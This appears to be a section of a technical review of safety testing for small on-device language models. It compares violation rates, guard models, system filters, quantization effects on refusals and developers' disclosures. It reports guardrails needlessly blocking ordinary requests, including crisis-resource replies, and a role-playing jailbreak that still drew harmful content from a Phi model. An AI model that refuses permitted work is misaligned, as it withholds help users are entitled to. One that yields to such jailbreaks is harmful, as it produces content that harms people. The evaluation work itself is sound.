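Apple and Microsoft both tested Phi-3-mini, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in 2024, which makes it possible to see how much a safety figure depends on the tester. Apple used a set of "over a thousand" hostile prompts and had people judge whether each reply broke its safety policy. Its own on-device model had a violation rate of 7.5 per cent. Gemma 2B, which Microsoft did not include, had a rate of 13.9 per cent. For the four models that both companies tested, the results were:

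| Model | Apple: violation rate | Microsoft: unsafe XSTest prompts not refused | Microsoft: defect rate, writing harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 1.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 24.4% | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.3% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Phi-3-mini has the best result of the four models in Microsoft's conversation test and the second worst in Apple's test. This disagreement is at least partly due to the kind of test, rather than to each company's test favouring its own model, because Microsoft's XSTest results rank the four models in the same order as Apple's graders did. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match only one time in 24. Apple's test and XSTest both penalise a model for going along with a harmful request, while the conversation test penalises only replies that GPT-4 considers fairly severe.

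Some of the differences in Apple's figures could be due to chance. The 2.6-point gap between Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 is smaller than its margin of error, which is 3.7 points with about 1,000 prompts. The gap of nearly 11 points between Phi-3-mini and Gemma 7B is far larger than its margin. Both companies' results suggest that Mistral 7B was the least safe of the four models, but they do not establish whether Phi-3-mini or Llama 3 was safer.

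Apple's choice of prompts helps explain why its violation rates are so much higher than Microsoft's defect rates. Apple removed prompts that consistently drew harmless replies from different versions of its model. If a model fails on 150 of 2,000 prompts and the tester removes 1,000 that it always handles well, its violation rate doubles from 7.5 to 15 per cent. This filtering probably made the test harder for Apple's model than for the others, which could have failed on some of the removed prompts, so Apple's lead is more impressive.

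Apple's policy is also broader. Its test covers harmful content, sensitive topics and factuality, and Apple publishes one rate for all three. A confident false statement about a politician could count as a violation for Apple, whereas Microsoft would look for it under grounding, if at all. GPT-4's results suggest that this breadth, or the difficulty of the prompts, had a large effect on the rates Apple published. The five models Apple compared with its server model, including GPT-4, had violation rates between 22.6 and 47.5 per cent. However, GPT-4 refused 199 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest when Röttger and colleagues tested it. Apple used a newer version of GPT-4, but the update alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

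The tests also used different judges. Apple had several people grade each reply and combined their ratings, while GPT-4 graded the replies in Microsoft's conversation test. Apple says that human evaluation matches users' experience better than some benchmarks graded by a language model, and people can notice an insinuation or a dangerous omission that GPT-4 might miss. But Apple's graders applied the policy Apple had used to train its own model, which Phi-3-mini and Gemma had not been trained to follow. Microsoft's models had a comparable advantage in the conversation test, since GPT-4 had also written some of their safety training data. Independent researchers wrote XSTest, so it gave neither company this kind of advantage, and the Phi-3 models did less well on it than in Microsoft's own test.

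Apple and Microsoft may also have tested different versions of the same models. Apple lists exact versions, such as Gemma 1.1 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, while Microsoft gives only names and sizes.

Apple did not publish an over-refusal rate alongside its violation rates, so its model's low violation rate could partly reflect excessive caution. Its side-by-side comparisons provide some evidence against this. On a general set of 1,393 prompts, graders preferred one of the five competing small models to Apple's on-device model, by 38.3 to 29.7 per cent. On the safety prompts, they preferred Apple's model to all five, choosing its replies 43 to 71 per cent of the time and the competitor's 6 to 16 per cent. Apple says the graders found its replies more helpful as well as safer, which would be surprising if the model had mostly given curt refusals. But these prompts were hostile, and a refusal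 is often the best reply to them. Apple would have needed a test like the safe half of XSTest to measure whether the model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. In its 2024 post, Apple acknowledged that its safety benchmark was limited and said it was continuing to red-team the models.

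## Filters and guard models that run beside the model

Unlike safety training, a filter leaves the model unchanged and controls whether its text reaches the user. Filters are easier to correct, since a developer may only have to change a threshold instead of retraining the model and shipping it again. They are also easier to remove, because an app maker can choose not to install one, while removing trained refusals requires altering the model's parameters.

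### One request, two checks

Suppose someone types into a diary app that a former partner has threatened to kill them, and asks for help writing this up for the police. The app adds its own standing instructions and sends everything to an input check, usually a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories). If the classifier accepts the text, the language model writes a draft. An output check then examines the draft, often together with the request, because a reply such as "yes, twice a day" is hard to interpret without the question. The app shows the draft only after this second check.

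If the model declines a request, the app receives the refusal as ordinary text and can display it. If one of the checks blocks the request, the app typically gets an error instead and needs its own message for the user. Blocking this request would be a mistake, but a crude filter might well do it because the request mentions a death threat.

The output check is meant to catch harmful text that results from requests that look innocent, perhaps because the user disguised them. In Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app makers, an Apple engineer compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. If the input check misses 30 per cent of harmful requests, the model complies with 20 per cent of those and the output check misses 30 per cent of the resulting drafts, then 1.8 per cent get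 through, provided the failures are independent. They may not be independent, because Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's small guard model, starts from the same pre-trained model as Llama 3.2 1B, so a slang term missing from one model's training data is probably missing from the other's.

Adding checks also increases false alarms. If two checks each wrongly block 8 per cent of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they will block about 15 per cent.

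### The cost on a phone

On a server, a company can run the guard model on separate hardware. On a phone, it takes memory from the main model and adds to the user's wait. A model's weights need roughly

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

so Llama 3.2 1B, with about 1.2 billion parameters, needs 0.6 gigabytes at 4 bits, and a 3-billion-parameter model needs 1.5. Meta's most compressed guard model, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, takes 0.44 gigabytes. That adds 73 per cent to the memory for the 1B model's weights and 29 per cent for the 3B model's. The ordinary Llama Guard 3 1B takes 2.8 gigabytes, more than either of the models it would be guarding. The relative cost also rises as main models shrink. Apple (2025) compressed most of its 3-billion-parameter model to 2 bits per parameter, or about 0.75 gigabytes, and Meta's compressed guard model would add nearly 60 per cent to that.

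*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) also reports the compressed model's speed on a Motorola phone. The model took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, then generated at least 30 tokens a second. A verdict of "safe" is very short, so most of the delay comes before the first token, and two checks could add about five seconds. However, Meta's researchers used only the phone's CPU. Google's much higher speeds for Gemma 4 on a phone's GPU suggest that the delay could be far shorter.

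An output check also interferes with streaming, in which an app shows an answer word by word as the model writes it. An app that waits to check a complete 500-token answer from Gemma 4 E2B would show nothing for nearly ten seconds. It could check the answer in pieces instead, but then the user may read part of a harmful answer before the filter stops the rest.

An app maker can avoid loading a second model by having the main model also do the checking. NatashaTheRobot, a developer who blogs about Apple software, tried this with Apple's on-device model. She ran the check in parallel with the main request and hid the result if the check failed. This approach needs almost no extra memory, but the checks were often wrong in her tests.

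### Guard models that anyone can download

Llama Guard classifies a prompt, or a prompt and a reply, as "safe" or "unsafe". If it classifies the text as unsafe, it also lists by number which of 14 categories apply.

To make the compressed version, Fedorov and colleagues started with the pre-trained Llama 3.2 1B. They removed the four of its 16 layers that changed their input least and narrowed the others, which reduced the size from 2.8 to 2.1 gigabytes. Storing each of the main weights in 4 bits reduced it to 0.9 gigabytes. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the method divides the weights into groups of 256 and gives each group a step size, equal to its largest weight divided by 7.5. It then rounds each weight to a whole number of steps from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the step is 0.02, and a weight of 0.047 becomes two steps, or 0.04. Compressing the table that converts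 tokens into numbers in much the same way reduced the model to 0.5 gigabytes.

The last reduction in size came from removing unused tokens from the output layer, which works only because a guard model's output is so limited. Llama 3.2 chooses each token from about 128,000, but Llama Guard needs only 20: "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few marks. Removing the rest saved 131 megabytes. To recover lost accuracy, Meta distilled the small model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3.

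They report two measures on Meta's internal test set. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard model flags. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Language | Llama Guard 3 1B: F1 | False positives | Compressed version: F1 | False positives |
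|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 9.0% | 0.904 | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 1.2% | 0.873 | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 6.0% | 0.847 | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 11.1% | 0.897 | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 8.4% | 0.855 | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 10.8% | 0.844 | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 8.8% | 0.782 | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 9.9% | 0.825 | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 8.3% | 0.833 | 12.1% |

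By the researchers' own figures, the compressed model matches or beats the ordinary one on F1 in four of the eight languages other than English (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese), though they say five. False positives are a bigger problem, because compression lowered the rate only in English and raised it in six languages, more than doubling it in German and multiplying it by six in French. A German-language app that used this model could block 135 of every 1,000 harmless messages, although everyday messages are probably easier to classify than Meta's test items. The 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flags only 2.3 to 6.0 per cent of harmless items, depending on the language, but at 14.9 gigabytes it is far too big for a phone.

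F1 does not show how much harmful text gets through, either. A score of 0.90 could mean that the model catches 90 per cent of harmful items, or 95 per cent with more false alarms. Fedorov and colleagues also warn that the model may misjudge topics that require current facts, such as elections and defamation, and that attackers may be able to manipulate it.

Google's equivalent is ShieldGemma, which the ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, built from Gemma 2 in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. An app maker gives it one policy at a time, such as a rule against hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The model's probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No" then give a score. In the team's tests this was

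score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

The app maker chooses the score at which to block. A homework helper might block at 0.3, while a tool for lawyers who handle violent evidence might block at 0.8. The drawback on a phone is that each policy needs its own check, whereas Llama Guard covers all 14 categories at once.

The team concentrated on sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content and harassment, which match four of the five kinds of content that Google forbids for Gemma 4. The fifth is the sexual exploitation of children, so an app maker who wants a dedicated check for that has to find one elsewhere.

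Most of ShieldGemma's training data was machine-generated, and the generated examples were all in English. To save labelling effort, Google's team favoured examples on which an earlier Gemma model was unsure, then had three people label each one. On Google's own test prompts, the 2B version had an F1 of 0.825 and the 27B version 0.830. Both did worse on models' replies, at 0.743 and 0.758. The smallest version therefore performs almost as well as the 27B version in English, at least on these tests. But these are "optimal" F1 scores, calculated at whichever threshold gave the best result. An app maker has to choose a threshold in advance, so will probably get a somewhat lower score.

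Both companies found that their guard models beat GPT-4 on their own test sets. This is weak evidence that the guard models are better, because GPT-4 wasn't trained on either company's policy. Neither guard model checks images, but Google later released one that does, described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025).

### Filters built into the operating system

The filter comes with the operating system for Gemini Nano, Phi Silica and Apple's on-device model, so app makers get it without doing anything.

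On Android, apps reach Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three layers of protection. Google trains the model to be "safety-aware". When it trains an adapter for a particular app, it includes safety data for that use where applicable. AICore then filters both the prompt and the output before the app receives anything. Google has therefore described some safety tuning for Nano, but it gives detail only about the tuning in the adapters.

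Zhang and Couque say that the filters work "without any loss in quality", but they give no error rates, and any filter that sometimes blocks harmless text reduces quality. AICore also keeps no record of prompts or outputs and has no direct access to the internet. This is good for privacy, but Google cannot find the filters' mistakes by reading AICore's logs.

In 2025 Google made Gemini Nano available to app developers through ML Kit, its toolkit for adding machine learning to apps. InfoQ's *Google Brings Gemini Nano to ML Kit with New On-Device GenAI APIs* (2025) lists functions for summarising, proofreading and rewriting text, and for describing images. Ready-made functions leave less room for misuse than an open text box, though users can still paste any text into a summariser.

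Apple's Foundation Models framework gives app makers access to the company's on-device model. Its guardrails check both the model's output and its input, which includes the app's instructions, the user's prompts and calls to outside tools. If the guardrails block something, the app receives an error. Apple advises app makers to ignore the error if the user did not ask for the output, and otherwise to explain that the app can't process the request or to offer an alternative.

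Developers complained during testing that Apple's guardrails blocked ordinary news stories and questions about camping. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple employee recommended a permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news. The employee said this turns the guardrails off, but the model may still refuse because of its training. The app then depends mainly on the model's trained behaviour, plus any checks its developer adds. Pandey and colleagues later measured needless refusals more systematically.

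One developer notes in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that the permissive setting does not cover structured output, in which the model fills in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, another developer reports that a request for structured information about the snooker player Judd Trump triggered the guardrails even with the permissive setting on. The player's surname may have been the reason.

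Blocks like this can themselves be a safety problem. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a developer's post, describes an app in which people talk through why they want to use social media. The app uses structured output to have the model judge whether the user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can show crisis resources. The guardrails often block the reply, so the user sees no resources. The developer asked Apple for more specific errors, which would let an app respond differently to a message about self-harm than to, say, a sexual one.

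In 2025, Apple added language-specific training data to its guardrail models while keeping a multilingual adapter. By June 2026, it was describing the guardrail models themselves as language-specific. This may reduce the kind of disparity that Meta's figures show, but Apple has not published accuracy figures by language.

App makers also agree by contract to follow Apple's Acceptable Use Requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them, according to the copy of a developer clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. An app maker who chooses the permissive setting therefore still has a contractual duty to prevent prohibited uses. In its enterprise agreement, Apple (2025) defines an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model for a purpose the requirements permit.

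Windows gives app makers finer control over Phi Silica's filter than Apple gives with its two settings. By default, Microsoft filters prompts and responses in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. App makers can set the level for each category, separately for prompts and responses. The default level, medium, is also the most lenient one available, so they can only make the filter stricter. The documentation is unclear about where the limit lies, because it lists content with a severity of 3 both as allowed at the medium level and as blocked by Windows. The sample code also uses the "high" level, which the same page describes as unavailable. App makers who care about borderline content will have to test how the filter handles it.

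The filter belongs to a set of Windows functions that also includes image tools, so it will probably remain when Aion Instruct replaces Phi Silica.

Microsoft also offers Phi models through Azure. Its *Configure content filters* describes a cloud filter that uses the same four categories and, by default, blocks both prompts and replies at medium severity. Optional detectors cover jailbreaks and copied text and code. A phone would struggle to run all of this alongside a language model. Microsoft says the filter runs alongside Azure's "core models", which leaves it unclear whether Phi is included by default, so anyone using Phi there would need to check the settings.

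### When an app maker adds no filter

None of these system filters protects users of apps built on downloaded weights. If the app maker installs no guard model, the only safeguards are the model's training and the instructions the app gives it.

The companies that release open weights make the app maker responsible for filters and guard models. In its model card for Phi-3.5-mini, *Phi-3.5-mini instruct (128k)*, Microsoft tells developers that they "should assess outputs for their context" and use safety classifiers or their own solutions. The card recommends safeguards specific to each language, and extra ones for uses such as health or legal advice. Microsoft also advises Windows developers who bring their own models to test them and use content filters. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 describes the model as one part of a larger system, to which developers should add safeguards. Google likewise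 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers who use Gemma.

Microsoft recommends a filter for Phi but does not require one. It states in the model card that nothing there restricts or modifies the licence, and the MIT licence does not require a filter. Apple similarly tells app makers that they are "still responsible" for what their apps do, but it also supplies a filter that is on by default and requires guardrails by contract.

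Giving app makers much of the responsibility is reasonable, because they know who their users are and the model's developer does not. But some people download a model for their own use, and some app makers will ignore the advice. The developer can still protect users in both cases through safety training.

Size and price are fairly weak reasons to leave a filter out of an English-language app on a recent phone, since Meta's compressed guard model needs less than half a gigabyte and is free to download. Developers of German-language apps have a better reason to hesitate, because the same model wrongly flagged more than one in eight harmless German items in Meta's own test.

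## Whether the model that was tested is the model that ships

A safety result applies to the configuration tested, which includes the model's parameters, their numerical precision, and any adapter, system prompt and sampling settings. Before shipping the model on a phone, a developer may quantize the parameters to compress them, add an adapter for summarising and write a system prompt. An update may later replace the whole model. Any of these changes could alter how often the model refuses. A system prompt can have a large effect, as it did on Phi-4-multimodal's guesses about sensitive traits. The effect of quantization is easier to miss because a quantized model can do as well as the original on standard capability tests.

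### How rounding can turn a refusal into an answer

Suppose a model is choosing the first word of its reply to a borderline request, and the choice is between "Sorry" and "Sure". The gap between the two words' scores is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, where the inputs represent the request. In a toy version with weights of 0.047, −0.031 and 0.069 and inputs of 10, 20 and 5, the gap is

0.047 × 10 − 0.031 × 20 + 0.069 × 5 = 0.195

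in favour of "Sorry", which gives that word a probability of about 55 per cent if no other word competes. Now round the weights to 4 bits with a step of 0.02. They become 0.04, −0.04 and 0.06, and the gap becomes

0.04 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 + 0.06 × 5 = −0.1

so "Sure" is ahead. No weight moved by more than 0.009, but a model that always picks the likeliest word now starts to comply, and the rest of a reply tends to follow from its opening. If the original gap had been 4, the same errors would have reduced it to about 3.7, and the probability of "Sorry" would have slipped only from 98.2 to 97.6 per cent. With other inputs the errors can add up the opposite way and turn an answer into a refusal.

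*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) attributes the errors of quantized models that choose and use software tools to rounding, which mostly changed decisions that were already close. The compressed models therefore made more of the same kinds of mistakes as the originals, and only 0.18 per cent of the failures were of a new kind. If refusals behave similarly, the requests to recheck after compression are those that the original model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

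### Rounding during training and afterwards

In post-training quantization, the developer finishes training the model and then rounds its weights. Some methods use sample text to choose the rounding, but the model gets no chance to adjust. In quantization-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights while it is still learning. Apple computes them as

rounded weight = s × ( clamp( round(W/s + z), q_min, q_max ) − z )

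where W is the original weight, s the step size, z an offset, and clamp limits the result to the values that the chosen number of bits allows. Apple's on-device model has only four values per weight, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the step. Rounding is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so training would normally get no signal about which way to move a weight. Apple uses a standard workaround that ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustment.

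If rounding makes the model answer a request it should refuse during this training, the loss rises and training can correct the error, provided that the data includes such requests. Apple repeats the uncompressed model's training stages with fewer steps. It then trains a further adapter on the same mixture of data to recover lost quality, so some safety data was presumably present throughout.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that quantization with training tends to harm safety, while the results for rounding the weights after training are mixed. It cites *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which included tests of quantization with fine-tuning on data chosen only for usefulness. Apple uses a different procedure, so the finding is a reason to test Apple's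 final model but not evidence that the model is unsafe.

### Which version each developer tested

In October 2024 Meta released compressed versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B that were 56 per cent smaller on average. According to OODA Loop, Meta made one set with quantization-aware training and the other with SpinQuant, a method it offered to developers who care more about portability than accuracy. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) states that the compressed models "apply the same quality and safety requirements" as the originals. This suggests that Meta checked them, but it doesn't show how they performed, and Meta's model card gives no refusal rates.

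Apple's features run on the 2-bit model with adapters. That model came out in 2025, so Apple's safety results from 2024 do not describe it. In its account of the compression, Apple explains how it recovered quality but does not mention whether it ran the safety tests on the finished 2-bit version, and it gives no refusal rates from before and after. Pandey and colleagues, by contrast, audited the model as app developers receive it.

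Google's account of its Gemma 4 tests does not distinguish between the 16-bit weights and the compressed phone versions, so readers cannot tell whether compression affected the results.

Storing the weights of Phi-3-mini at 4 bits reduces their size from 7.6 gigabytes to about 1.9, which makes the model practical on a phone. Microsoft's safety tables list the Phi-3 models by name and size, with no separate entry for a 4-bit version. The break-fix results may well apply to a 4-bit version, but Microsoft's figures do not establish that they do.

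Gemini Nano is the most complicated case. According to InfoQ, each of Google's ready-made functions for Android apps builds on Nano by adding a small adapter for that function, a fixed prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Google evaluates the functions with automated raters and other checks, so it tests the finished combinations. But InfoQ presents this as quality assurance and does not establish that each function had its own safety test. Such tests matter because the safety data that Zhang and Couque describe for adapters may differ between functions.

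### What happened to refusals in controlled tests

Outside researchers have compared refusals before and after compression, mostly on copies that they or other third parties made. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) has the best controls. Kaya gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B at 16 bits and to a 4-bit copy made by simple rounding. The 16-bit model complied with 45.0 per cent of them and the 4-bit copy with 34.8 per cent.

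The copy had become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while its refusals of the ordinary safe prompts in XSTest hardly changed. Of two other small models, Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, but Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often at 4 bits when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. According to an AI judge, the rate rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent. Kaya's own reading of a sample suggested a larger increase of 19 points, with a margin of error of about 14.

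Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among nearby weights, or replacing them with random noise, shifted the models in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error shifted each model the opposite way from the original errors, although neither shift was significant on its own. The direction therefore depended on the particular errors, which differ between compression methods. Errors half the real size still made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, while its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

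*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and quantization format, including several for Llama 3.2 3B. Kaya and Kadadekar both used AI judges, and Kadadekar's prompts included plain harmful requests. The formats they both tested include AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to guide the rounding. Q4_K_M is a common format for running models on laptops.

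| 4-bit format, Llama 3.2 3B | Kaya: change in jailbreak prompts answered | Kadadekar: change in harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | −10.3 points | Not tested |
| MXFP4 | −16.0 points | Not tested |
| GPTQ | −5.2 points | −20.9 points |
| AWQ | +1.0 point, within chance | −22.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | +2.5 points, within chance | At most 2.7 points either way, for all six models |

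A minus sign means a more cautious model in Kaya's column and a less cautious one in Kadadekar's. The two studies therefore disagree about GPTQ and AWQ, though both found that Q4_K_M changed little. They used different prompts and different software to make the quantized copies, and Kaya's experiments suggest that the difference in software alone could explain the disagreement.

In Kadadekar's most alarming result, Llama 3.2 1B's refusals fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while a measure of text quality rose by about 8. Rounding should not normally improve a model's writing that much, so something else may have differed between the copies and the original. The result still supports Kadadekar's main point that a good quality score is no reason to skip a safety test, but it is weaker evidence that 4-bit rounding in general removes most of this model's refusals.

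Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, found a much smaller effect on the same model. They gave 100 harmful prompts to 16-bit models and to copies in yet another 4-bit format, and counted how many replies changed category:

| Model at 4 bits | Refused before, answered after | Answered before, refused after | Net change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
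| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the refusals lost after compression and conclude that compression systematically weakens safety. Their figures don't support this for Llama and Phi, which refused more prompts overall after compression, though only the change for Llama is too large to easily attribute to chance. The study used a crude test that counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a warning attached would have counted as safe.

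Some changes in individual replies are expected. In Kaya's tests, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts for 8-bit copies, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The ten lost refusals for Phi-3.5-mini still matter to anyone who sends one of those requests, but they do not show that the 4-bit model is less safe overall.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists, rather than an AI judge or a keyword search, rate replies from the larger Llama 3.1 8B to 1,067 difficult questions. The linguists rated 90.6 per cent of replies safe at 16 bits, 90.8 per cent with a 4-bit method called QUIK, and 78.8 per cent with a 2-bit method. Gibberish and repetition accounted for nearly half of the fall at 2 bits, but the share of unsafe replies also rose, from 7.4 to 13.5 per cent.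 A different 2-bit method lost only about 4 points in a separate test with an AI judge. These results suggest that 2 bits are riskier than 4, though neither 2-bit method trained the model with rounding as Apple does.

Apple also stores the cache of past tokens at 8 bits, which can affect refusals too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, a study of 11 models, found that compressing the cache removed 15.2 per cent of Mistral 7B's refusals, while its text prediction worsened by only about 3 per cent. On a Qwen model, one common 8-bit format changed about 30 per cent of the decisions tested, roughly 150 times the rate for plain 8-bit rounding. The number of bits alone is therefore not enough to determine whether Apple's cache is a risk.

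The effect of compression on safety may also depend on the language. Al Hakim and colleagues found that compression reduced the safety of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters more in Korean and Arabic than in English. They reduced the loss by keeping the weights that mattered most for safety and fairness at 16 bits. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, but the weights would then take twice as much memory as at 4 bits, which is a lot for a phone.

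None of these tests covers Apple's 2-bit model, Gemma 4's phone versions or Meta's own compressed releases. The evidence doesn't show that ordinary 4-bit copies of small models are generally less safe, but it also doesn't justify assuming that their safety is unchanged.

### Updates and other people's copies

The developer of a closed model can change its configuration after an app maker has tested it. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a page for developers, explains that AICore manages the model's updates. Apple says the design of its framework lets the company keep improving the model "under-the-hood". Such changes can alter what the model refuses in an app even if the app's code stays the same, so a safety result needs to specify the model version, and the name "Gemini Nano" is not specific enough. Notes on a conference talk from AI Engineer (2026) link the coming Gemini Nano 4 to Gemma 4, but that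 link does not extend to the versions already on phones.

Other people make altered copies of open-weight models. *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct AWQ*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a third party's 4-bit copy and reprints Meta's model card, so a reader could easily assume that Meta's account of its safety work applies to the compressed copy. Copies may also be tuned further, and *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the purpose is harmless.

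An app maker can deal with both problems by running a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts on every new build, with the same system prompt, adapter and settings that users get. It can then compare overall rates rather than single replies, which change too easily. Kaya's 400 prompts gave a margin of error of about 4 points, small enough to detect the change in Llama 3.2 3B but too large to detect a shift of 2 or 3 points.

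## What each developer disclosed and what it left out

Of the four companies, only Microsoft gives safety figures for the newest model in its family, the 15-billion-parameter Phi model of March 2026. Google and Apple used to publish such figures but now describe their results in words, and Meta gives no figures for Llama 3.2. An app maker who tests a new build will want the developer's own figures for comparison.

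The table compares what the companies' own documents contain. "Partly" means that the information is incomplete or that results are given only in words. "No" means that the developer's main account of the model's safety omits the item. "Not found" means that the documents are unclear or that no relevant document was found.

| Item | Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, 2024 | Gemma 4, 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, 2024 | Gemini Nano, 2023 to 2026 | Apple on-device, 2024 | Apple on-device, June 2026 |
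|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data described | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Red-team size | Partly | No | No | Not found | No | No |
| Absolute harm rates | Yes | No | No | Not found | Yes | No |
| Results by harm category | Yes | No | No | Not found | No | No |
| Results for the small size itself | Yes | Partly | No | Not found | Yes | No |
| Over-refusal | Yes | Partly | No | Not found | No | No |
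| Safety testing by language | Yes | No | Partly | Not found | No | Partly |
| Named remaining weaknesses | Yes | No | Partly | Not found | Partly | No |
| Test prompts released | Partly | No | Not found | Not found | No | No |
| Outside tester | No | No | Not found | Not found | Partly | No |

No company states how many people attacked its small models. Microsoft comes closest. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* lists 17 members of the AI Red Team among its contributors, but does not state how many of them tested Phi-3 or for how long. Microsoft also used public test sets such as XSTest, so anyone can rerun part of its evaluation. PyRIT, the software its red team used to automate attacks, is open source, but the team's own prompts are not public.

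None of the companies clearly reports that an outside organisation tested these models. Apple's outside testers in 2024 followed Apple's guidelines, and Microsoft's red team was part of the company, though independent of the people who trained Phi-3.

A row of "yes" entries does not mean that a model is safe. Some of Microsoft's published results are poor, and a competitor's unpublished ones may be better. Chung and Badhe (2026), who both work for Google, handle this problem sensibly in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, an audit of privacy documentation for systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft. They give the lowest score only when there is evidence that a protection is absent, and record "undetermined" when evidence is missing. If a company asserts a protection that outsiders cannot inspect, they rate it as nominal at best. By that standard, Google's claim of minimal policy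 violations for Gemma 4 deserves some weight, but much less than a table of results would.

### From figures to words

In 2024, Apple published its on-device model's violation rate next to those of five competing small models. In its June 2026 post, Apple still gives precise figures for quality, such as listener ratings of 4.15 out of 5 for the new synthetic voice and 3.87 for the old one. On safety, Apple says only that the latest models "show significant progress".

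Apple had a reasonable excuse in June, since the models were still in beta and it expected to improve them. It promised a technical report "later this summer" with updated evaluations and benchmarks, but did not say whether these would include safety results. The previous year's report came out quickly, on 17 July, after Apple announced the models in June (Apple, 2025).

The 2026 report does not seem to have appeared by late October, when the finished models were already running on people's Macs. Simon wrote on 25 October that Apple had published no model card for AFM 3 Core Advanced either, so he compiled one from what he could observe. The Mac's system log showed two safety models of about 300 million parameters each. Their names suggest that one classifies requests and the other checks images. The process that runs them took up 0.7 of the 2.0 gibibytes of memory that Apple's models were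 using. Apple's post mentions guardrail models but not their number, size or error rates.

Google stopped publishing safety scores for its Gemma models in 2025. Its reports on the first two generations, both from 2024, had tables of scores on public tests of toxicity and bias, with a separate column for each model size. The 2025 Gemma 3 report replaced the tables with a statement that the violation rate was low. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* claims improvements "in every category of content safety" but doesn't list the categories measured or give any scores.

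Google has also dropped a useful caveat about the languages in its safety tests. Its model card for Gemma 3 said that the tests used only English prompts, and the card for Gemma 3n, a version designed for phones, said that the prompts were mainly English. The Gemma 4 card advertises support for more than 35 languages, but its account of the safety results does not mention which ones Google tested. Google may have started testing in more languages, or it may have just removed the sentence.

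The old tables were useful mainly because readers could compare the same measurements across generations. If Google had kept them, readers could have checked whether its own tests showed the deterioration that an independent study later found in Gemma 3.

Meta also disclosed less over time. In 2023 it published violation rates for each size of Llama 2, including the 7-billion-parameter model, but its model card for Llama 3.2 includes none.

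Microsoft was most open in 2024. It reported that a role-playing strategy still got harmful content out of Phi-3.5-MoE, and it did not claim to have fixed this. With that warning, someone building a game with talking characters would know to test long role-playing conversations before release, even with the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, which the red team had not tested by hand. Microsoft's later accounts give less detail, and its 2026 report reduces the safety results to two defect rates.

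### Gemini Nano's missing model card

Google does not appear to have published a model card for Gemini Nano. Its 2023 report on the Gemini family includes Nano but concentrates on the larger models. Chung and Badhe used Google's documentation for Nano, as revised on 8 September 2026, in a privacy audit that did not cover the quality of the model's answers.

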